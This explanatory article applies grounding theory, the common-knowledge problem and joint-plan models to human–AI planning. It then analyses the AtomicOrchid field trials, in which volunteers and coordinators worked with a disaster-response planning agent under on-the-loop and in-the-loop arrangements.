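# Common ground and mutual awareness in planning between people and AI agents

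## What people and planning agents must share to plan together

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two parties share and that each takes the other to share. The term comes from the study of conversation. Researchers now also apply it to people who collaborate with software to plan journeys, work schedules, rescue operations or programming jobs.

Two parties can have the same plan in front of them and still lack common ground about it. Suppose a woman asks a planning agent to get her to Lyon on Friday, cheaply. The agent proposes a train that arrives at 18:10 and a hotel near the station, and she approves. She wants to be in Lyon for dinner with a friend at 19:30, but she never mentions it. The agent records the task as "Lyon, Friday, lowest price", and the arrival time is just a result of its price search. On Friday morning the railway cancels the train, and the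 agent rebooks her on a cheaper one that arrives at 21:40. The new booking is better by the agent's record, but it makes her miss the dinner. She and the agent had the same itinerary but different understandings of its purpose, and nothing on the screen gave either of them a reason to ask.

### Planners, agents and initiative

A planner is software that generates a plan, using a search or optimisation algorithm or a language model. An agent is a software system that acts on a task, and it may contain a planner. A classical planner takes in a formal description of the starting state of the world, the goal, the available actions with their required conditions and effects, and usually some constraints and costs. It produces a sequence or schedule of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Some algorithms can guarantee that no plan has a lower total cost, but only relative to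 the description. The planner cannot account for anything missing from the description, such as a dinner that nobody entered.

A language model takes in text: the request, the conversation so far, and any documents and tool results the surrounding system supplies. It produces a plan in prose or code, or just the next action. It can fill gaps from general knowledge, such as the fact that people who travel on a Friday evening often have somewhere to be. This helps when the guess is right, but a wrong guess can be harder to find than a missing line in a formal description, because the guess isn't written down for anyone to inspect. With either kind of planner, a difference between the planner's model of the task and the person's is called a model mismatch, and the Lyon trip contains one.

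A plan, or a change to one, remains a proposal until the other side accepts it. When the situation or the constraints change, the planner may have to replan, which means generating a new plan or redoing the rest of the old one. In mixed-initiative planning, either the person or the software may propose, change or question parts of the plan. In her introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), Marti Hearst described mixed-initiative interaction more broadly as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to at the most appropriate time.

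In the 1990s, interface researchers disagreed about whether to build agents that sense what a user is doing and act on the user's behalf, or better tools for people to operate by hand. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research argued for combining the two approaches and illustrated twelve design principles with LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook mail and calendar program. LookOut estimates from the text of an open email how likely the user is to want to schedule something, then uses that estimate and the consequences of a wrong guess to decide whether to act, ask or wait. If the text implies a day and time, LookOut fills in an appointment for the user to correct. If the text gives only a vague time, such as "some time next week", it opens the calendar at that week and leaves the rest to the user.

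Horvitz justified this on the grounds that undoing a bad guess takes effort, while doing less, but correctly, still moves the user forward. It also helps build common ground, because the width of the calendar view shows the user how much the software has worked out. Another of the twelve principles is that the system should remember recent exchanges so that the user can refer back to them. LookOut handles single appointments, though, which a user can check at a glance. In a plan with thirty steps, the user's and the agent's understanding can differ in many more places, most of which will not be visible in any one view.

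### How something becomes common ground

Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991) gives the standard account of how people build common ground. They compare conversation to a piano duet. The players must agree on content (the same Mozart piece) and coordinate the process by adjusting to each other's tempo. Both kinds of coordination draw on common ground, and the second requires the players to update it moment by moment. Clark and Brennan call adding something to common ground "grounding."

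Grounding has two phases. In the presentation phase, one party puts something forward, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On this analysis, he had not succeeded in asking his question until her "no" showed that she had understood it. Similarly, a plan on a screen is only a presentation until the other party shows that they have understood it.

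Clark and Brennan argue that people ordinarily look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming so unless they hear a complaint. They describe three common forms of this evidence. A listener may acknowledge what was said ("uh huh", a nod), take the relevant next turn, such as answering a question, or keep paying attention. If every "uh huh" needed an "uh huh" of its own, the chain would never end. The relevant next turn and continued attention prevent this because neither requires a separate acceptance.

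Clicking "approve" under a plan is an acknowledgement, which is weak evidence that the person has understood the plan. A question about step four is a relevant next turn and reveals much more about what they have understood. With a person in the loop, the agent's plan takes effect only after the person approves it, so the design at least requires an acceptance. With a person on the loop, the plan takes effect by itself while the person watches and may step in. The agent then proceeds because no one has objected, which people usually find insufficient as evidence of understanding when they deal with one another.

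How much evidence of understanding the parties need depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is the point at which both sides believe that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time, because one wrong digit makes a telephone number useless. An expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump named each part, waited for an "okay", and only then explained where it went. Partners can also apply different criteria to the same exchange. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps testing a five-year-old's grasp of a game long after the child is satisfied. With planning software, the more likely problem is that the person approves in a hurry and the software has no criterion unless its designers gave it one.

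People also try to minimise the work that both parties do between the start of a contribution and its mutual acceptance. Clark and Brennan call this the principle of least collaborative effort. It replaces an older principle that speakers should produce flawless utterances with the least effort of their own, and it explains why people willingly offer a rough description and let the listener fix it. In planning, a sketchy proposal followed by two corrections may therefore take less joint effort than a long questionnaire or a finished forty-line plan.

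Clark and Brennan list eleven costs that make up this effort. The speaker does the work of formulating and producing an utterance, the addressee does the work of receiving and understanding it, and both share the rest, including delays, changes of speaker, mistakes and repairs. People are brief partly because talking and typing take effort. Generating a page of plan with a language model takes almost no effort, but reading it takes as much as ever, so the effort of writing no longer limits the plan's length. A reader who gives up halfway and approves the plan has accepted something she has not understood.

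The effort needed to establish common ground also depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan name eight properties in which media differ, three of which matter especially for plans.

Visibility means that the parties can see each other. Even on video, people may see each other's faces but not what each is doing or looking at. A person typing to an agent typically sees neither, and won't notice that it has opened the wrong file unless the interface shows this.

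Reviewability means that a message remains available for the partner to go back to. This is the chief advantage of writing a plan down instead of only saying it aloud.

Revisability means that the sender can revise a message before the partner receives it. In letters and email this is harmless, since the recipient sees only the final version. A live plan on a shared screen can also be revised after the partner has accepted it. If the agent rewrites step six after the person has read and approved it, the two no longer have common ground about that step, and the person has no cue that it changed.

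Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (1998), writes that people who are not together in the same place at the same time tend to ground larger instalments than people talking face to face. Planning agents that deliver a whole plan at once take this to an extreme, so a misunderstanding in step two affects every later step that depends on it before the reader can object.

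### Why certainty is out of reach, and why that is usually tolerable

So far "sharing" has covered two different conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if each member knows it, even if each believes that nobody else does. It is common knowledge if, in addition, each knows that each knows it, each knows that each knows that each knows it, and so on without end. These terms can confuse newcomers because *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), an earlier paper by Clark and Edward Schaefer, traces the idea behind common ground both to David Lewis, who wrote of "common" knowledge, and to Stephen Schiffer, who wrote of "mutual" knowledge. When Clark and Brennan write "mutual knowledge", they mean something closer to the encyclopedia's common knowledge. Here "mutual knowledge" always has the weaker sense.

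In an example from Geurts (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had addressed one email to both, her visit would be common ground between them. Similarly, when a planning agent privately notifies each member of a team about a new schedule, each member knows the schedule but doesn't know that the others do.

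What people can do sometimes depends on whether a fact is common knowledge or just something each of them knows. Halpern and Moses (1990) show this with an old puzzle in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that they themselves are muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes. Both children already knew what their father announced, but they could not have worked out the answer without the announcement. Telling each of them privately would not have helped.

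Halpern and Moses wrote for designers of computer networks, and their definition of knowledge suits software. A processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the processor could not tell apart from the present one, given its own history. This requires no view about machine minds, so it covers planner and person alike. They write E for "everyone in the group knows". If φ is some fact, Eφ is mutual knowledge of it, E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and common knowledge C is the whole infinite series:

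Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

The coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, shows how hard the full series is to obtain. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

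General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B knows, but B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B realises that A will not attack without it. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then A has the same doubt. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but its sender cannot be sure it arrived.

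No number of messages is enough. Suppose some protocol succeeds, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it can. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two generals always attack together, the other must attack even if it did not arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary and fewer would have been enough, which is a contradiction. That leaves zero messages, but then B has never heard of the attack. Halpern and Moses derive the general result that a simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and that no group can gain common knowledge through messages that might fail to arrive. Any protocol that never risks a lone attack therefore never produces an attack.

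Messages between a person and a planning agent rarely get lost on the way to the screen, but the person may not notice them. An unread notice does no more to establish common ground than one that was never delivered. An agent can confirm that it displayed a change, but usually not that anyone read it. The person also cannot be sure that a correction she typed in passing changed the agent's record of the constraints.

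People still manage to coordinate, partly because few tasks require both certainty and simultaneous action, as the generals' attack does. Without the need for certainty, the problem is easy under ordinary conditions. If each messenger has an independent one-in-ten chance of capture, A can send three with the same message and attack regardless, and B will fail to join him one time in a thousand. Halpern and Moses point out that such protocols exist, given suitable assumptions about delivery. Halpern later warned, in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, that the chance of loss is often hard to characterise in the situations the puzzle represents.

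Randomness can limit the risk of disagreement even when an adversary chooses which messages to destroy. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, analyse an algorithm in which one party secretly draws a random number between 1 and R, the number of message rounds, and attaches it to its messages. Each party tracks the depth of its knowledge that everyone is ready (knowing it, knowing that everyone knows it, and so on) and acts at the end only if that depth reaches the drawn number. The parties' depths never differ by more than one, so at most one value of the draw can make some parties act and others not, and the probability of disagreement is at most 1/R. They also prove that no algorithm can do better. Ten rounds leave a risk of one in ten, and reaching one in a hundred takes a hundred rounds, which is a good reason to avoid needing this kind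 of agreement.

People avoid needing common knowledge by using the grounding criterion. They stop checking their understanding once it is good enough for the purpose, accept some remaining risk, and repair the misunderstandings that surface. Halpern and Moses describe a formal counterpart, in which parties may safely act as if they had common knowledge, provided that nothing they later encounter will contradict the assumption. For the Lyon trip, a single exchange ("I need to be there by seven") would have been enough.

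The approach becomes dangerous for steps that are both joint and irreversible, such as a payment that should be made only if someone else has already cancelled another. The designer can demand stronger evidence for these steps, but each extra confirmation raises a new doubt about whether it was received. It is often better to change the plan so that one side acts only after seeing the result of the other's step.

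### What a joint plan adds

A person and an agent may both understand a list of steps and still have no plan together. In the 1990s, computer scientists studying collaboration tried to define what is missing. They began with Martha Pollack's account of a single agent's plan, which consists of a belief that certain actions would achieve the goal (a "recipe"), a belief that the agent can perform them, an intention to perform each one, and an intention to achieve the goal by performing them. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner adapted this to two agents in their SharedPlans model, published in 1990. *Collaborative Plans for Group Activities* (Grosz and Kraus, 1993) extended the model to larger groups and to actions that themselves require several agents. It also lets a group contract out some of its actions, which suits agents that hand subtasks to other agents.

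The members of a SharedPlan mutually believe that they have a common goal and a recipe for achieving it, which may still be incomplete, and that particular members can and will do particular parts. Each member intends to do their own part and also intends that the whole plan succeed. The second intention gives members a reason to help each other, or at least to stay out of each other's way. Grosz and Kraus (1996) explain in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* that the original model was designed so that no agent has to intend to perform another agent's act.

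Theorists agree that a group's plan is more than the sum of its members' plans, but disagree about what else it requires. According to *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that ordinary intentions, beliefs and mutual beliefs are enough if they interlock in the right way, without any special group intention. This view is convenient for software designers because they don't have to decide whether an agent can be part of a "we". They only need to ask what its stored goals will lead it to do, whether it will carry out the steps assigned to it (its plan compliance), and whether it will notify the person before dropping a step.

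Notification is central to the most influential practical account, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004). They studied relay races, motorway traffic and football coaching as well as conversation, and hold that joint activity depends on a Basic Compact. This is an agreement, usually tacit, to work together, give up some short-term goals for the joint one, help repair common ground when it fails, and tell the others before leaving.

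In one example of a convoy, Bob does not know the way home from a party, but Alice, who lives near him, does. He could follow her car without her agreeing to lead, but she may then run a yellow light or lose him in traffic, and if he takes a wrong turn, she may conclude that he now knows his way. Once both have agreed that she will lead, Alice slows down and avoids clever short cuts.

Given such a compact, Klein and colleagues require that the parties be able to predict and redirect one another, and that they maintain enough common ground. In their account, common ground erodes continually because people see different data, carry different workloads and interpret the same events differently, so the parties must routinely repair it. Repair is difficult because of a trap they call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One party believes that the other knows something. The other does not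 know it, and does not know that he ought to, so he does not ask. The first party takes the lack of a question as confirmation that he knows.

One of their cases concerns a flight from Dallas to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead and proposed a new route, the captain agreed, and air traffic control approved it. The dispatcher, who had about thirty other aircraft to handle, considered the matter closed. Then the next control centre along the route rejected the change and put the aircraft back on its original plan. The controller there had received the revised route but not the reason for it, and was concentrating on other traffic. The captain accepted, assuming that the controller knew about the weather. The aircraft was trapped south of the storms, circled until it ran low on fuel, and then flew through the weather to land.

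Klein and colleagues describe another case, in which a single word caused a misunderstanding. One of them asked an assistant to send a colleague his "presentation" for a talk in Vienna. He meant everything he had used on an earlier occasion, including the exercise handouts, but she sent the slide file. The colleague's confirmation that he had received it made matters worse, because receiving a message doesn't show that someone has understood it as the sender meant it. Klein and colleagues doubt that a rule of reporting back would have caught the error, since the assistant was sure what the word meant. They think the best protection would have been to tell her the purpose, which was for the colleague to run the same session again.

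The evidence comes from incidents selected for analysis, so it shows how such breakdowns unfold but not how often they occur. The advice still applies to planning agents. If a user states the purpose of a plan, the agent can check every later change against it.

### Keeping up with a changing situation

Once execution begins, the parties need situation awareness as well as agreement. Situation awareness is one party's grasp of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting how they will develop. A traveller who sees "cancelled" on the departure board has reached the first level. She reaches the second when she realises that the train is hers, and the third when she foresees that the later train will make her miss dinner. An agent can also fall short at any level, for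 instance by registering the cancellation without working out its consequences.

Mutual awareness is each party's up-to-date knowledge of what the other is doing, has noticed and intends to do next. Both parties may have excellent situation awareness and still lack mutual awareness. For example, the traveller and her agent may both learn of the cancellation within a minute, and each buy a replacement ticket.

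Common ground is what the parties have established, such as the goal, the agreed steps and the meaning of "cheap", and it lasts until somebody changes it. Awareness is knowledge of the current state of the activity, and it goes out of date unless something refreshes it. Klein and colleagues instead count that current state as part of common ground. There is a case for that, since neither lasts long without the other, but the two need different remedies when they fail. Missing common ground calls for a question or an explanation, while lost awareness may need only a visible status line.

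Klein and colleagues recorded an exchange in an operating theatre that shows common ground and mutual awareness working together. A senior anaesthetist had left during a quiet stretch of brain surgery. While he was away, the patient's heart rate dropped, and the resident corrected it, which temporarily sent the rate too high. The senior came back, glanced at the monitors and remarked, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was racing. The resident replied that this was better than "nice and bradycardic", or too slow. The senior could see the current heart rate on the monitors, and the reply told him what had happened while he was away and that the fast rate was less dangerous. The short reply was enough only because both already knew which danger mattered more in that operation. The elements of this kind of awareness and the displays that support it belong to the execution of a plan.

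For planning, then, six things have to pass between person and planner, and each has to travel in both directions.

| What they share | From the person to the planner | From the planner to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the plan is for, including purposes that seem too obvious to mention | The goal as the planner has recorded it, and the quantity it optimises |
| State | Facts the software cannot observe, such as a dinner or a phone call | What it has observed, how recently, and what it has assumed |
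| Constraints | Which limits are firm and which are preferences | Which limits it applied, and any it could not meet |
| Assignments | Which steps she will do herself, and which the agent may do without asking | Which steps it will carry out or pass to other software, and which are waiting for her |
| Reasons | Why she insists on a step or rejects it | Why it chose this step over the obvious alternative |
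| Next steps | What she is about to do or change | What it will do next, and what would make it stop or replan |

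## Field trials of a planning agent in a simulated disaster

Researchers from the universities of Nottingham and Southampton tested a planning agent with volunteers who had to run around a campus and carry out its instructions. Cameras recorded several moments when the planner's record of events differed from the volunteers' understanding of them. In *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (2017), Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues compared an agent that instructed the volunteers directly with one whose plans a coordinator had to approve first. They identified common ground between people and agent, and mutual awareness in planning, as critical to mixed-initiative planning.

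Fischer and colleagues' main evidence is video. Four researchers with camcorders followed the players and a fifth filmed the control room. The group matched the footage to the game's logs to find when people formed teams or chose tasks. They treat the counts below, which come from only two sessions of each version, as a supplement to the footage.

### The game

In AtomicOrchid, eight field players with smartphones spread out over 400 by 400 metres of campus, including a lake. They have thirty minutes to bring virtual targets to a drop-off zone before a virtual radioactive cloud covers the area. Each player is a medic, a fire-fighter, a soldier or a transporter, and each kind of target needs a particular pair of roles, such as a medic and a fire-fighter for a victim. To rescue many targets, players have to keep changing partners.

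The designers split up the information on purpose. Only the headquarters can see the whole cloud, while a field player sees just the radiation level where he is standing. Health runs from 0 to 100 and falls by 0.02 points per second for each unit of radiation, so a player who stands in the worst of the cloud, at level 100, dies within fifty seconds. The players know things that the headquarters and the planner do not, such as that they are tired or that something blocks the path.

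In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, a 2016 paper on the same system, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues mention players running and screaming as a sign that the stress was real. Most of the players were students, though, and each player received £15 for the afternoon. They risked much less by ignoring an instruction than a firefighter would by ignoring an order.

### How the planner chooses

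The planner produces a list of assignments. Each one asks two named players to take one numbered target to a drop-off zone. Ramchurn and colleagues model the choice as a multi-agent Markov decision process. Such a model specifies the possible states of the world, the joint actions open to the group in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and the rewards. Here a state contains the radiation level at every point of a grid, the health, position and current task of every player, and the position and status of every target. The team earns a reward for each target it delivers and pays a cost for effort and for injuries. A policy π picks a joint action for every state, and its value from state s is

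V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)

or the immediate reward R plus the value of every state s′ that might come next, weighted by its probability.

Eight players and seventeen targets on a grid of 50 by 55 cells give more than 2 × 10⁴⁰⁰ states, too many to compute the best policy, so the planner approximates. To value the assignment of a pair of players to a target, it simulates many times what would follow and averages the outcomes. It then selects the set of assignments with the highest total value in which no player has two tasks and no target has two teams. Finally, it finds each player a route that avoids the forecast cloud.

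In simulation, this method completed 71 per cent of the tasks and kept every responder alive. Simulated responders who went to the nearest task completed 41 per cent, and all of them died. But the planner's estimates assume that nobody refuses a task, and the model doesn't represent a person's wish to stay with her current partner.

The designers dealt with refusals by giving players a reject button. According to *Social Implications of Agent-based Planning Support for Human Teams* (Jiang, Fischer and colleagues, 2014), a rejection became a constraint on the next plan, so for one minute the planner would not send that player to that target. But recomputing everyone's plan after each refusal is slow, and people may refuse the new plan as well. In *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response* (2015), Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues had the planner prepare for refusals in advance. Fischer and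 colleagues describe this later version of the planner.

Wu and colleagues add to each state a count of how often each player has refused so far, up to a fixed limit. They also add a rejection model, which gives the probability that exactly the players in some group N will refuse a plan. The value of proposing plan a in state s, before anyone has refused, is then

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + P(all accept) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) + Σ P(only N refuse) · V(s, N has refused)

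where the last sum runs over all the groups that might refuse, and each refusal carries a penalty. With eight players and a limit of three refusals each, Wu and colleagues put the growth in the number of states at a factor of 6,561. An ordinary search gets lost in long chains of refusals in which nobody rescues anything. Their algorithm therefore makes two passes. The first plans as if everyone always accepts. The second goes back through the resulting tree of plans and works out, at each point, what to propose next if particular players refuse. When someone does refuse, an alternative is ready.

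Suppose the highest-scoring plan is worth 10 points but players accept it only one time in five, while a plan that keeps existing teams together is worth 8 and everyone accepts it. If each refusal loses a point, trying the first plan and falling back on the second yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (8 − 1) = 7.6 points on average, so the planner does better to propose the 8-point plan immediately. The planner can therefore account for a preference without a record of the reason for it.

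### Before the planner

The first version of the game had no planning agent. A headquarters with a map and a broadcast text channel tried to direct the players. In *Supporting Team Coordination on the Ground*, Fischer, Jiang and colleagues (2014) used the game to work out what such teams need. Players mostly ignored headquarters and coordinated face to face with whoever was nearby.

In one such session, Ramchurn and colleagues counted 43 task instructions from the coordinator. Players brought up 15 of them in conversation and chose to follow 10, but only 2 led to a rescue, because people misread which target or partner the coordinator meant. The team rescued 8 of 16 targets, 6 of them on its own initiative. The coordinators later complained of having too many variables to keep in mind.

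The designers changed the next version in response to three practical complaints. Players wasted time describing where a target was ("near the crossing"), so the designers gave each target a number on the map. Old messages misled people, so they added a timestamp to every message. Players also rarely replied to the headquarters, which had to guess from moving dots on a map whether anybody had understood, so the designers added buttons for accepting or rejecting a task. All three changes reduce the effort of grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense. A number makes it easy to establish which object somebody means, and a button is an easy way to signal understanding, like saying "uh huh" in conversation.

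### When the planner gave the instructions

In the second version the planner sent its assignments straight to the players' phones. The headquarters was on the loop, meaning it could watch and send text messages but could not change the plan. The planner made a new plan for everybody whenever a pair delivered a target or a player pressed "reject".

Over two sessions the planner issued 51 assignments. Players accepted 24 and explicitly rejected 11. The rest did not get an answer from both partners. Jiang and colleagues found that players actually followed 30 of the 51. Players often carried out an assignment without pressing the button to accept it, so the planner's record of who had agreed to what was wrong even when the team was doing what the planner had proposed.

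Whether players followed an assignment depended heavily on what it did to their team:

| What the assignment required | Assignments | Followed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the current partner for a new target | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| Change partners after finishing a task | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Drop a task already under way | 18 | 4 | 22% |

Players also followed only one of the seventeen assignments that paired people who were far apart. Ramchurn and colleagues found that partners were 12 metres apart on average in the assignments that players accepted, and 86 metres apart in those they rejected. Since interruptions often came with a new and distant partner, there are too few cases to separate the effect of distance from that of breaking off a task.

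The video shows why changing partners was hard. One player, LT, had finished a task and was standing at the drop-off zone with three others when the planner paired her with NW, who was out of sight. She read the target number aloud, but nobody reacted. She walked back and forth beside the group while two of its members planned their next move. She set off only after NW sent a message asking where she was and someone pointed it out to her. When she found NW two minutes later, the planner had already given NW another task. The planner's model did not account for the difficulty of leaving a group. Jiang and colleagues call the delay, argument and awkwardness a "hidden cost" of forming new teams.

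The headquarters could do little to help. A colleague of the researchers ran it in each session, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. Sixteen of its 147 messages concerned who should do what, and the players carried out 5 of those. Most of the others warned people about the cloud or suggested a safe route, and the coordinators said afterwards that they felt they were supporting the planner. Occasionally they knew better than the planner, as when it calculated that the cloud would reach a target before the players could. The coordinator sent them anyway and they rescued the target, because the planner had underestimated how fast they ran.

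Even so, the two teams with the planner did better than the one without it. They rescued 12 and 11 of 16 targets, compared with 8, and their average health at the end was 91 and 72, compared with 40. The comparison covers only three sessions, each with different people, so one energetic or cautious group could account for much of the gap.

### "Do they know we are already on the task?"

One sequence, which Jiang and colleagues transcribe at length, shows the planner and two players losing track of each other within about a minute. The players, AW and HB, had just set off for target 44 when headquarters announced that it was out of reach. Four seconds later the planner split them up, sending AW to the same target 44 with KD, and HB to target 31 with AR. AW and HB swapped partners without complaint. They had been walking for only seventeen seconds, everyone was within sight of everyone else,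 and both had received their new instructions at the same moment.

Twenty-five seconds after AW and KD set off, the planner undid the swap, pairing AW with HB for 44 and KD with AR for 31. AW laughed and turned round. KD wondered whether the other two had already gone and said that if so, "we can just decline and carry on". Both men pressed "reject" and kept walking towards 44.

Fifteen seconds later AW received an assignment to target 46 with a player called YF. AW and KD stopped, and KD asked, "Do they know we are already on the task?" Six seconds later AW received another assignment, to target 37 with LC, who was standing in view at the drop-off zone. AW started towards LC. KD read out an old message from headquarters that said they would not reach 44, and proposed going to 46 together. AW replied that he had a new task with LC. KD found that he had no task and followed AW.

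The planner did not have the knowledge that KD was asking about, and the button had made things worse. AW rejected the assignment because he wanted to go on to 44 with KD. Under the rule that Jiang and colleagues describe, the planner treated his rejection as a refusal to go to 44 and barred him from it for a minute. Other players expected that rejecting an assignment would get them a different partner for the same target, but it did not.

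A rejection could also lead to a replan that changed the whole team's tasks. About a quarter of all replans followed a rejection (6 of 25 by Jiang and colleagues' count, 8 of 32 by Ramchurn and colleagues'). Players elsewhere on the campus saw their assignments change for no visible reason, and the players who had made the rejection seemed unaware that they had caused the change. One pair agreed to ignore the planner after it interrupted them.

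### Putting a coordinator in between

For the third version, the designers involved headquarters in the planning. One coordinator watched the map, and a second worked at a new screen that listed the planner's proposed assignments and the confirmed ones in separate columns. The planner made a plan only when the coordinator asked for one. The coordinator could drag players and targets into different combinations, approve the result, stop a task under way, or tick a "keep" box to protect an assignment the next time the planner ran. An indicator beside each confirmed task showed whether the two players had accepted it, rejected it or not responded. Players could now only request to reject a task, and the coordinator made the final decision.

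Usually this went smoothly, and the coordinators approved 34 of the planner's 45 proposals unchanged. In one exchange, they noticed that a pair carrying target 43 would end up near target 36 and agreed to send the pair there next. After the pair dropped off 43, a coordinator asked for a plan. The planner independently proposed sending them to 36, and he confirmed it two seconds later.

In a second episode, players CE and KH were on their way to target 03 when the coordinator asked for a plan for the others, and the planner proposed sending CE and KH to 06. "What? Why am I getting?" the coordinator said, and then he saw that one of the two had not pressed the button to accept the earlier task. The planner counted a pair as busy only once both had accepted, so it treated these two as free. The coordinator could see on the map that they were walking in the right direction. He ticked "keep" beside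 their current task and asked for a new plan, which left their task unchanged, and he confirmed it. The repair took 24 seconds, and CE and KH never found out about it.

In Clark and Brennan's terms, the two players had given good evidence of acceptance by taking the relevant next turn, which was to start walking. The planner recorded only the acknowledgement. A person who could read both kinds of evidence caught the error, and the "keep" box let him correct the planner's record instead of arguing with the players by text message. But the repair depended on him noticing the error. Elsewhere in these sessions, the coordinators approved proposals quickly and without discussion, which broke up teams unnecessarily. Fischer and colleagues group this with the complacency that other researchers have found among people who supervise automation.

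In the third episode, all the players were waiting in the drop-off zone at the start of a session when the planner proposed four assignments. The coordinator said, "Why, it is stupid," replaced three of the four targets with ones right beside the radioactive cloud, and pressed "confirm". He explained to his colleague only afterwards that they should get the far ones first. The team completed just one of the three new assignments. The other two were cancelled, and two players died trying to fetch a target from the cloud.

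His idea may have been reasonable, since the cloud would soon have covered those targets. But the planner had a forecast of the cloud's movement and a penalty for injured players, and the screen showed neither beside its proposal. He couldn't tell whether the planner had overlooked the far targets or rejected them as too dangerous. When he made changes, the screen checked only that each pair had the right roles for the target. Fischer and colleagues recognise that they can only guess whether a visible reason would have stopped him, and the session can't show how the original plan would have turned out.

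### Did the coordinator's approval make the difference?

Fischer and colleagues report a large improvement between the second version and the third, though the underlying counts complicate the comparison. When the planner instructed players directly, they accepted 47 per cent of the assignments and completed 42 per cent. When a coordinator approved the plan, they accepted 77 per cent and completed 72 per cent.

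| | On-the-loop | In-the-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments the planner proposed | 51 | 45 |
| Assignments the coordinators created by hand | – | 5 |
| Assignments that reached the players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 | 30 |
| Completed | 21 | 28 |
| Targets rescued | 23 of 32 (71.8%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The percentages for the third version leave out the assignments that the coordinators discarded. Measured against all 50 assignments that the planner or a coordinator drew up, acceptance is 60 per cent and completion 56 per cent, which roughly halves the gap. That calculation probably understates the third version's performance, because the planner sometimes proposed a good pairing twice, before and after a replan, and because sifting out bad proposals is the coordinator's job. The original percentages are a fair measure of how often players received an instruction they could use, which matters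 to people who are running, but a weaker measure of how well the planner and the coordinator planned together.

The two versions were almost equal on the game's main outcome, the share of targets rescued. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the third version had 40 targets over two sessions, which gave each team 20 to find instead of 16. Teams in the third version rescued more targets in total, 28 against 23.

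The statistical tests are also inconclusive. Fischer and colleagues find both differences significant (p = .003 in each case), but the tests treat every assignment as an independent observation. The assignments came from two sessions per version, in which the same few people interacted repeatedly, so a single stubborn pair or sharp-eyed coordinator would affect many data points. Fischer and colleagues also warn that differences between the groups and their changes to the interface may have influenced the result.

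The second version sent players their tasks as text, with the target's number and a rough compass direction. The third version showed the task as an overlay on the phone's map, which Fischer and colleagues think did much to reduce confusion about where to go and with whom. It also had two people at headquarters instead of one, and it let coordinators control when replanning happened, so they could wait until a team was free.

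The timing alone might account for much of the improvement. Eighteen of the 51 assignments in the second version interrupted a task, and players followed only four of those. They followed 26 of the other 33, or 79 per cent, which is close to the 77 per cent they accepted in the third version. The first figure measures what players did and the second measures which button they pressed, so the match is only suggestive. Still, a planner would not need human approval to leave busy teams alone.

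A small pilot by Wu and colleagues suggests the same. Eight volunteers worked with a planner that replanned after each refusal. They rejected eight plans and completed 75 per cent of the tasks in 19 minutes. Eight others worked with the two-pass planner, which had learned from earlier trials that people refuse assignments that split teams or involve distant partners. They rejected no plans and completed 80 per cent of the tasks in 17 minutes, without losing any health. Each planner was run only once, so this is weak evidence, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it is conclusive. But no coordinator had to approve the plans, so some of the disagreement in the earlier trials looks like a fault in the planner's model of its users, which better modelling can reduce. A person in the loop helps most with problems that nobody modelled, such as a player who forgets to press a button.

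None of the trials tested how trained crews would behave. The AtomicOrchid figures come from volunteers with an hour or less of preparation. However, emergency responders validated a related prototype, *HAC-ER* (2015), which includes task planning for people on the ground.

### What the designers concluded

Fischer and colleagues based their requirements on both the successes and the failures. Some requirements describe features that the third version already had and that people visibly used. Others are proposed features whose absence seemed to cause trouble, and these remain untested in the game.

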